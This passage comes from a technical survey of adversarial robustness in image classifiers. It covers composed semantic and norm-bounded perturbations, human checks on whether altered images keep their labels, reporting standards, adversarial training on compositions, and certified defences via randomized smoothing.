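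For example, suppose the score starts at 1.1, and noise and the move can each lower it by at most 1. Either attack alone leaves the score at 0.1 or higher, so the label doesn't change. With $N=49$, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the mixture lowers the score by 1 through the move and by $47/49\approx0.96$ through noise. The score ends at −0.86, so the classifier is wrong.

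Even two kinds of norm-bounded noise can be stronger in a mixture if the classifier is not linear. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a two-class problem with $\ell_\infty$ noise and $\ell_1$ noise. The $\ell_1$ bound limits the sum of all changes, so the attacker can change a few numbers a lot. One non-linear classifier errs on at most 35% of inputs against the union, but every classifier errs at least half the time against the mixture, which is no better than guessing. Two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget is enough to erase the information in the many weak numbers, which leaves the attacker a third of the $\ell_1$ budget to erase the strong one.

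They then evaluated both attackers on networks trained against both types of change, using 1,000 test images. The rotations went up to 30 degrees and the shifts up to three pixels.

| Dataset | Types of change | Robust accuracy, union | Robust accuracy, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ noise, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
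| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise and $\ell_1$ noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

These results fit the theory. Mixing noise with rotation lowered accuracy by 21.2 and 9.7 points, and mixing two kinds of noise lowered it by 3.1 points. Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point drop as no gain over the union, but it amounts to 31 images.

Extra attempts may explain part of the larger drops. The mixed attack draws random rotations and shifts, runs a separate noise attack on each and keeps the worst result. A fair control would run the same number of noise attacks on the unrotated image. Still, a drop of 21 points with a shared budget suggests that mixing is dangerous even when the attacker doesn't get two full budgets.

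An evaluator of semantic compositions could borrow this idea and report accuracy under the union of the attacks, under the shared budget, and under the full composition. If most of the drop in accuracy appears only under the full composition, it probably comes from adding up the attacks' budgets.

### Two mixed chains from Mao and colleagues

Mao and colleagues motivate their method with the chain mentioned earlier, a spatial attack followed by a one-step gradient attack, which produced a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. This comparison can't show that a chain searches better than an ensemble, because the chain applies both attacks to the same input, each with its full budget. It is also unclear whether the 26% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the ensemble's error rate were 50%, the chain's would be 63% if the increase is relative and 76% if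 it is in points.

Their test without a norm limit uses a task from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. In the full contest, an attacker may submit any image. The image counts if every human judge agrees that it clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle, and the attacker wins if the model confidently gives the other answer. The model may abstain, but a single confident mistake breaks the defence.

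The organisers planned a warm-up with fixed attacks before the contest. Brown and colleagues expected many defences to fit these attacks and fail against others. Mao and colleagues took the top two defences from the leaderboard, LLR and TRADESv2, and built their pool only from the warm-up's attacks, each at its warm-up strength. They searched on 1,000 training images and tested the result on 250 test images. Both defences had nearly 100% accuracy under each attack alone, but fell to around zero under fog, fog and SPSA combined.

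Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences severely overfit to the single attacks. This matches the organisers' prediction and is probably right, but the result does not show how much the search contributed. All five strong chains they illustrate apply two changes, such as fog, blur, lower contrast or rotation, and then run 100 steps of SPSA at a budget of 16/255. In four of the five, neither earlier change uses optimisation, so only SPSA adapts to the model. SPSA may simply work well on any degraded picture.

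A few runs that take little compute would help to settle whether the choice of sequence matters. An evaluator could apply SPSA after one layer of fog, after one layer of thicker fog, and after two corruptions picked at random. If all of these also bring accuracy close to zero, the choice matters little. If only two layers of fog do, the search found a sequence that is more effective than these alternatives.

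The larger set is easier to justify here than in the comparison with rotation, because the contest was meant to lead to unrestricted attacks. Its rules allow a foggy picture of a bird if everyone recognises the bird. Surviving the warm-up showed only that a defence could resist the listed attacks one at a time. However, the contest requires unanimous judgements, and Mao and colleagues offer only a page of example pictures as evidence that their images remain clear. Under the rules, even a few valid images would be enough to defeat a defence, provided the model made confident mistakes on them and did not abstain.

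### Whether people still recognise the images

If an altered image no longer shows the original object, the model's new answer is not a mistake. A shift in hue can make an orange look like a lemon, and ImageNet has a class for each. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack changes its answer on 70 of them, leaving 20% robust accuracy. If people find that 14 of the 70 altered images no longer show the original object, only 56 successes are valid, and the upper bound on robust accuracy is 34% until someone finds valid adversarial examples for those 14 images.

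Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people, separate three requirements that informal definitions tend to blur:

1. People give the altered image $x'$ the same label as the original $x$.
2. The model, which was right about the original, gives a different label.
3. People do not find the altered image noticeably more modified than an original. If $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, the average ratings may differ by at most a tolerance $\Delta$:

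$$\bigl|\,\mathbb E[R_H(x')]-\mathbb E[R_H(x)]\,\bigr|\le\Delta.$$

They set $\Delta$ to 0.2. Images are compared with others from the same dataset, so an old, blurry ImageNet photograph does not have to look perfect.

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants, who gave more than 34,000 ratings. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None produced images that passed as unmodified. Combining colour changes with rotation and noise leaves more traces than a colour change alone, so people would probably notice those images too.

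The images are still valid tests of robustness, because people can see that a picture is foggy and still call it a bird. An evaluator checking whether the model is wrong needs only the first two requirements. The third matters if the attacker has to avoid attention, for instance when a person reviews the images. A paper that describes its attack as natural-looking and successful needs evidence for all three.

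Automatic measures are a weak substitute. Sun and colleagues measure naturalness by $\ell_2$ distance, but brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 gives a distance of about 11.1, while painting a black 6-by-6-pixel square white gives only 10.4. The square gets the smaller distance even though it can hide the part of the picture that identifies the object, and brightening usually hides nothing. Fazlija and colleagues also cite evidence that standard perceptual measures do not reliably match human judgement. In their study, the language model GPT-4o did somewhat better, consistently flagging the altered images for four of the six attacks, but they recommend it only as a preliminary check.

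Norm-bounded noise does not always preserve an image's label either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 model. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their original label. A composition that includes the same noise can produce all of those images, so perfect robust accuracy against it is not a sensible target.

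### Which feasible set is the right one

The best argument for the larger set is that real-world changes to an image rarely occur one at a time. Someone who photographs a street sign at dusk, through a tinted window and with a tilted phone, changes brightness, hue and angle together. Hsiung and colleagues give similar examples: adjusting a camera's aperture changes brightness, and adding a filter to the lens changes hue and saturation. An attacker has even less reason to make only one type of change. On this view, testing with an ensemble of separate attacks gives a false sense of security, because it leaves out the combined changes that the model will face.

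The examples support testing combinations, but they do not by themselves support testing the worst-case settings, because in ordinary use nobody chooses a camera's aperture using a model's gradients. To estimate how often accidental combinations cause errors, an evaluator should draw combinations at random from realistic ranges and report the average error rate. The worst case is the right measure for an attacker who can choose the settings, but the evaluator then has to explain how that attacker controls the camera angle, the lighting and every pixel's noise at once.

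The opposing argument is that a defence should be judged against the threat model claimed for it. RobustBench ties every figure to a named threat model, and its evaluation function takes the threat model as an input. If a change of hue fools a network trained to resist noise of 8/255, that does not refute the claim made for the network. When the set of allowed perturbations is precisely defined, anyone can reproduce an attack within it, and sometimes prove a bound for the set. Without such a set, a researcher can always lower accuracy by adding another operation or widening an interval, and then report the result as a stronger attack.

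Very large sets can also make a benchmark less informative. When Hsiung and colleagues applied all six operations in a learned order, three CIFAR-10 networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had accuracies of 1.5%, 1.5% and 1.7%. Repeated runs varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the differences are too small to rank the three networks.

The two arguments support different conclusions from the same experiment. A composition that breaks an $\ell_\infty$-trained network shows that this training is not enough for a setting where colours and angles vary, but it does not refute the network's published $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. The claimed set is clearly the better basis for comparing two attacks, because otherwise the attack with the loosest limits tends to win.

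### What the low rank correlations mean

Hsiung and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on the top ten models of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard. They ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack and again under their composite attack, and computed Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties,

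$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The correlation with AutoAttack was 0.16 for the five semantic operations and 0.38 when the composition also included noise. The higher second value makes sense, because that composition contains the kind of noise that AutoAttack uses.

Hsiung and colleagues argue from the low correlations that evaluations within a norm limit may be incomplete and biased. "Incomplete" is fair, because for these ten models the AutoAttack ranking was a poor guide to the ranking under composed changes. "Biased" would mean that AutoAttack mismeasures what it sets out to measure. A low correlation with a different quantity can't show that, and it can't show which attack is stronger either.

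With only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and a rough 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The models also come from the top of a leaderboard, where accuracies are similar and small differences decide the ranks. A sample that ranged from weak to strong defences could give a quite different correlation.

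The leaderboard that Hsiung and colleagues maintain gives a more concrete picture. These were its top three CIFAR-10 models in 2022:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Five semantic operations | All six operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on composed perturbations | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| Trained with generated data | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| Trained with 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

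The three models rank in opposite orders under AutoAttack and under the composition, so an evaluator who saw only one of these columns would choose the wrong model for the other threat. The model in the first row has 24 points less robust accuracy than the third against noise and 53 points more against semantic changes. Unlike the other two, it was trained on the operations in the test, which explains part of its lead against semantic changes.

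### What a report has to state

A reader can tell a better attack from a larger threat model only if the evaluator publishes both the limits and the intermediate results:

1. Define the feasible set completely. List each operation and its interval, the permitted orders and repetitions, the rule for clipping or wrapping values, and any limit on the total change.
2. Name the threat model that the defence claims, and keep results from outside it in a separate column.
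3. Give the accuracy under each component, under their ensemble and under the composition, for the same images and at equal cost.
4. Explain when the attack stops and whether intermediate images count as successes.
5. Save the altered images, measure their distance from the originals, and have people check a random sample of the successes.

Papers omit the ensemble figure more often than any other. Hsiung and colleagues do not report it for their $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet50, so we cannot tell whether composing all six operations broke many more images than running them separately or hardly any more.

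Comparisons between papers require the same care. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) mostly used larger perturbation regions than Tramèr and Boneh. To compare the two sets of models, it adopted their limits of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2000/255 for $\ell_1$ noise on CIFAR-10 and tried to match the strength of their attacks. It also cautioned that the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh reported might fall further with random restarts, given the apparent lack of any mention of restarts in their paper. Their paper does list 20 restarts for CIFAR-10, which matters when interpreting the comparison.

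RobustBench and AutoAttack already have some of these features. RobustBench has a separate column for the worst case over AutoAttack and all other evaluations. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients may be misleading. Croce and colleagues added this warning after the case with the 30 restarts. A composite evaluation could print a similar warning whenever a component alone breaks an image that the composition missed.

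Fazlija and colleagues ask researchers to report details of the human check that earlier studies of unrestricted attacks typically gave only in part: who took part, how long they worked and for what pay, how the researchers chose the sample size, how they screened participants and caught inattentive ones, and how large the measured effects were. They test every participant for colour blindness, because people who can't see a colour change would rate it as more natural than it is. A study of labels should ask raters what the picture shows rather than whether it looks edited. If raters check 100 randomly chosen successes and none has lost its label, up to about 3% of all successes could still be invalid, at 95% confidence.

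Such a study costs little compared with days of searching on a graphics processor. Fazlija and colleagues plan to pay each participant £2.70 for 18 minutes, a base rate of £9 an hour. At that rate, 346 sessions would cost about £930 before the recruitment platform's fees.

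## Training and certifying models against composed perturbations

Hsiung and colleagues also use the composite semantic attack for training. In generalized adversarial training, they attack the training images with all six operations and train the network to predict the correct labels. This method produced the models that earlier sections describe as "trained on composed perturbations." Certification instead proves that no combination of perturbations within stated limits can change the predicted label, so the result doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

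### Generalized adversarial training

Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $B(x)$ for all the images that the six operations can produce from $x$. Training looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in B(x)}L_\theta(z,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the composed image with the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the network to lower the loss on that image. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, but its feasible set contains only bounded noise.

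Hsiung and colleagues apply the operations in a random or learned order, which is the same for every image in a batch. They tune each operation for seven gradient steps, so one pass takes 42 gradient evaluations per image, compared with seven for noise alone. Training from scratch was unstable, so they start from a network that already resists $\ell_\infty$ noise.

On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet50 on eight graphics cards took 16 hours with the attacks in random order and 28 hours with a learned order. A WideResNet34 took 28 and 55 hours, respectively. Training on ImageNet used only random order and still took about three days on 64 cards.

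### Gains and losses

The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 ResNet50 models. Both compositions use a learned order when attacking.

| Test | Trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Trained on compositions, random order | Trained on compositions, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.0% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Five semantic operations | 21.3% | 66.0% | 66.6% |
| All six operations | 3.7% | 18.8% | 21.8% |
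| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 49.2% | 38.7% | 41.9% |

Compared with the $\ell_\infty$-trained model, the model in the last column classifies about 4,530 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under semantic attack, but 730 fewer under AutoAttack and 490 fewer when there is no attack. It is the better choice if colours and angles vary, but the $\ell_\infty$-trained model is better if the attacker can only add noise.

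Training on compositions does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On the house-number dataset SVHN, the model trained on compositions had 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained one. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 6 to 8 points on all three datasets.

Learning the order during training helped mainly against noise. On the ResNet50, it added 3.2 points under AutoAttack but only 0.6 under the semantic composition. On the WideResNet34, it added 2.2 points under AutoAttack but subtracted 1.1 under the semantic composition. This may be because noise works best at the end of the sequence, and a learned order may put it there more often than a random shuffle does. If so, training with the noise always last would give most of the benefit without the need to learn an order.

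*StyleAT* (2026), a defence for face recognition, uses such a fixed order. It edits the training images with its own semantic attack, BoundStyle, and then runs PGD on the edited images. Adding the PGD noise did not reduce the model's robustness to BoundStyle.

### How much the attack contributes to training

A simpler method changes colours and angles at random, without searching for the worst case. Hsiung and colleagues tested this on the WideResNet34 by applying random semantic changes to the training set in advance, then using ordinary adversarial training to fine-tune an $\ell_\infty$-trained network on the altered data.

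| Training | Unaltered images | Five semantic operations | All six operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks only | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random semantic changes, then $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| Compositions, random order | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| Compositions, learned order | 83.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

Random changes produced about two thirds of the gain against the semantic composition, with no loss of clean accuracy. They produced about 40% of the gain against all six operations.

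Hsiung and colleagues conclude that both learning the order and tuning the strengths by gradient are essential. But their control removes both at once, and in the third row, training without a learned order works about as well against semantic changes. The gap between the second and third rows may also be smaller than it looks, because the random changes were made before training, and fresh ones in every epoch would have given the network more variety.

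### Testing with the attack used in training

Adversarial training rewards a network for anything that makes the training attack fail. The network may learn to classify every image in the feasible set correctly, or it may only reshape its loss so that a few gradient steps no longer lead to the remaining errors. Testing with the same attack cannot show which of these happened.

The SVHN results show how much this can matter:

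| SVHN model | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| Trained on compositions, learned order | 54.1% | 38.2% |

The second model looks slightly more robust to noise than the first under PGD, the noise attack used in the composition, but it is clearly less robust under AutoAttack. Its 28.2% accuracy under all six operations was also measured with PGD as the noise attack, so a stronger one would probably lower it too. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet50s, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by four to five points, so those results don't suggest the same problem.

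Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss on selected images across the whole interval of each semantic operation. The curves were lower and flatter after generalized adversarial training. Such a sweep doesn't follow gradients, so it is good evidence of real robustness on those images, but it covers one operation at a time.

The variable-length attack of Sun and colleagues tests models on unfamiliar sequences. They retrained five CIFAR-10 networks with generalized adversarial training and report that this greatly improved robustness, with accuracy under attack reaching over 50%. The longer sequences still did more damage than the five operations used once each, especially on ImageNet. There, they increased the attack's success rate more against generalized adversarial training than against the other four defences tested, though generalized adversarial training remained the most effective of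 the five.

The ranking held, but these models were less robust than they had appeared under the original attack. The large increase on ImageNet may mean that the models had adapted to the training attack. The original attack may also have already broken most images on the other defences, leaving less room for an increase there. Sun and colleagues had searched for the sequences on an undefended network, so a search on the defended models themselves could find stronger ones.

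### Architecture search with a composite attack as one score

A defender can change a network's architecture as well as its training. In *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) searched for architectures that do well on twelve accuracy scores: one on unaltered images, five under semantic attacks, five under norm-bounded attacks, and one under a composition of all five semantic operations with noise.

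The search avoids most of the usual computation in three ways:

1. It trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, so candidates don't need separate training.
2. It merges scores that rise and fall together, which leaves eight of the twelve.
3. It trains a small network to predict a candidate's overall score from its architecture. This predictor learns first from 200 architectures scored on 100 images each, then from a few promising ones scored on 5,000.

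With these shortcuts, the search took 0.5 GPU-days instead of 2.5. On CIFAR-10, the architecture it found averaged 71.75% over the twelve scores, compared with 71.36% for the next best. Its accuracy under the composite attack was 12.5%, compared with 11.44% for the next best. On CIFAR-100, its lead under that attack was only 0.05 percentage points.

These gains are small, and the composite attack counts for only one twelfth of the average, so robustness to it had little influence on the search. The decision to merge scores also rests on just five architectures, so few that some of the 66 pairs of scores would look related by chance.

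Training appears to matter much more than architecture here. After ordinary training, the best architecture in this search kept 12.5% accuracy against a composite attack with noise of 1/255 and one gradient step per operation. A standard ResNet50 after generalized adversarial training kept 21.8% against a stronger attack, with noise of 8/255 and ten steps per operation. Training the new architecture on compositions would show whether the gains from architecture and training add up.

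### How random transformations yield a guarantee

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies models with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier applies many random transformations to an image, runs an ordinary network on each result, and returns the most probable class. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

Suppose the random transformation is a brightness shift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau=0.4$, and the network classifies the image correctly for 90% of the shifts. If an attacker first brightens the image by $b$, the total shift is $b$ plus the random amount, so the attacker only moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to $b$.

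In the worst case, all the network's errors lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. They then begin 1.28 standard deviations from the old centre, and the share of correct answers is $\Phi(1.28-b/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $b=0.4$ the share is still 61%. It falls to one half only at $b=1.28\times0.4=0.51$, so no smaller shift can change the predicted class. In general, the guarantee holds for

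$$|b|<\frac{\tau}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the same formula for random noise on every pixel. Li and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 100,000 random draws per image, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

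Contrast and brightness together need one more step. Li and colleagues write the composition as $e^k(x+b)$, where $e^k$ is the contrast factor. If the attacker applies $(k,b)$ and the classifier then applies a random $(k',b')$, the result is

$$e^{k'}\big(e^{k}(x+b)+b'\big)=e^{k+k'}\big(x+b+e^{-k}b'\big).$$

This is again a single change of brightness and contrast, but the attacker's contrast has rescaled the random brightness by $e^{-k}$. Li and colleagues correct for this by replacing $p_A$ and $p_B$ with more cautious values $\tilde p_A$ and $\tilde p_B$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the random $k'$, the condition becomes

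$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2+\left(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\right)^2}<\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\right).$$

For example, with $\sigma=\tau=0.4$, a contrast factor of 1.2, a brightness shift of 0.2 and $p_A=0.95$, the correction lowers $p_A$ to 0.94, so the right side is 1.55. The two terms on the left are 0.46 and 0.60. Their combined length is 0.75, which is less than 1.55, so the prediction is safe. A similar check at a factor of 1/1.2 is enough to cover every combination in between.

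An attacker also gains nothing by repeating transformations that combine in this way. Two successive changes of contrast and brightness are equivalent to one, so the certificate covers a longer sequence as long as the combined change stays within the certified limits. This assumes that pixel values are not clipped between steps. Li and colleagues certify the change without clipping, whereas Hsiung and colleagues clip after every operation.

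### Rotation

Two successive rotations don't exactly equal one rotation by the total angle, because each recomputes the pixel values by interpolation. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, identified this interpolation error as the main obstacle and bounded it in three ways, with guarantees of different strength.

Li and colleagues' solution is to smooth with pixel noise instead of random angles:

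1. Rotate the image by each of several hundred angles, evenly spaced over the interval.
2. For each rotated image, compute the $\ell_2$ radius within which no change can alter the prediction, and let $R$ be the smallest of these radii.
3. Compute a distance $M$ such that every angle in the interval gives an image within $M$ of one of the rotated images.
4. Certify the whole interval if $M<R$.

To allow a brightness shift of up to $b_0$ and extra noise of $\ell_2$ length $r$ as well, they smooth over brightness too and require

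$$R>\sqrt{(M+r)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_b^2}\,b_0^2},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_b$ are now the standard deviations of the random pixel noise and the random brightness. Each component uses up part of the same radius. The certificate covers a single rotation of up to 10 degrees, for instance, but not automatically two rotations of 5 degrees, which the variable-length attack may use.

Certifying one image usually takes less than 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. The pixel noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of images against rotations of up to 30 degrees. Clean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended model. Under their attacks, the undefended model did about as well as the smoothed one.

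### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

Attacks give only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certificates supply the lower one. For the same classifier, images and feasible set,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Li and colleagues attacked their smoothed models with random sampling and with gradients, on the same 500 images they had tried to certify. The table shows four compositions on CIFAR-10. The last column counts images that have no certificate but survived the attacks.

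| Composition | Certified | Under attack | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 82.4% | 85.8% | 17 |
| Blur, shifts of up to 5 pixels, contrast and brightness ±10% | 58.2% | 67.6% | 47 |
| Rotation ±10 degrees and brightness ±10% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 29 |
| The same with $\ell_2$ noise of 0.05 | 64.2% | 71.2% | 35 |

In the first row, 412 of the 500 images have a certificate and 429 survived the attacks. The true robust accuracy on these images is thus between 82.4% and 85.8%, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. A better search over combinations of contrast and brightness could therefore break at most 17 more images. An undefended model kept only 9.6% accuracy under the same attacks, but that figure can't be part of the range because it comes from a different classifier.

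The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens as the compositions become more complex. With blur, shifts, contrast and brightness on ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of images, while the model classified 47.4% correctly under attack. They write that they could in theory certify all six of their transformations together, but they mostly stop at two because longer compositions look unrealistic and would require many more samples.

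Without a certificate, testing a classifier against attacks gives only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) averages a classifier's predictions over synthetic views of a radar image. With the same number of classifier runs, this method was more accurate under attack than smoothing with random noise, and it also improved accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracy under attack was measured against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower it.

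A certificate guarantees robustness only to the perturbations it covers, which is one reason to agree with the 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Li and colleagues' certificates don't cover hue or saturation, and their $\ell_2$ noise budget of 0.05 is a tenth of the usual one, so they can't provide a lower bound for Hsiung and colleagues' six operations.

Hue might be the easiest gap to close. If hue wraps around the colour wheel, a classifier could average its predictions over all possible hue shifts. A further shift by the attacker would leave that average unchanged, so the guarantee would cover every hue shift. However, the classifier could no longer use hue to tell an orange from a lemon.
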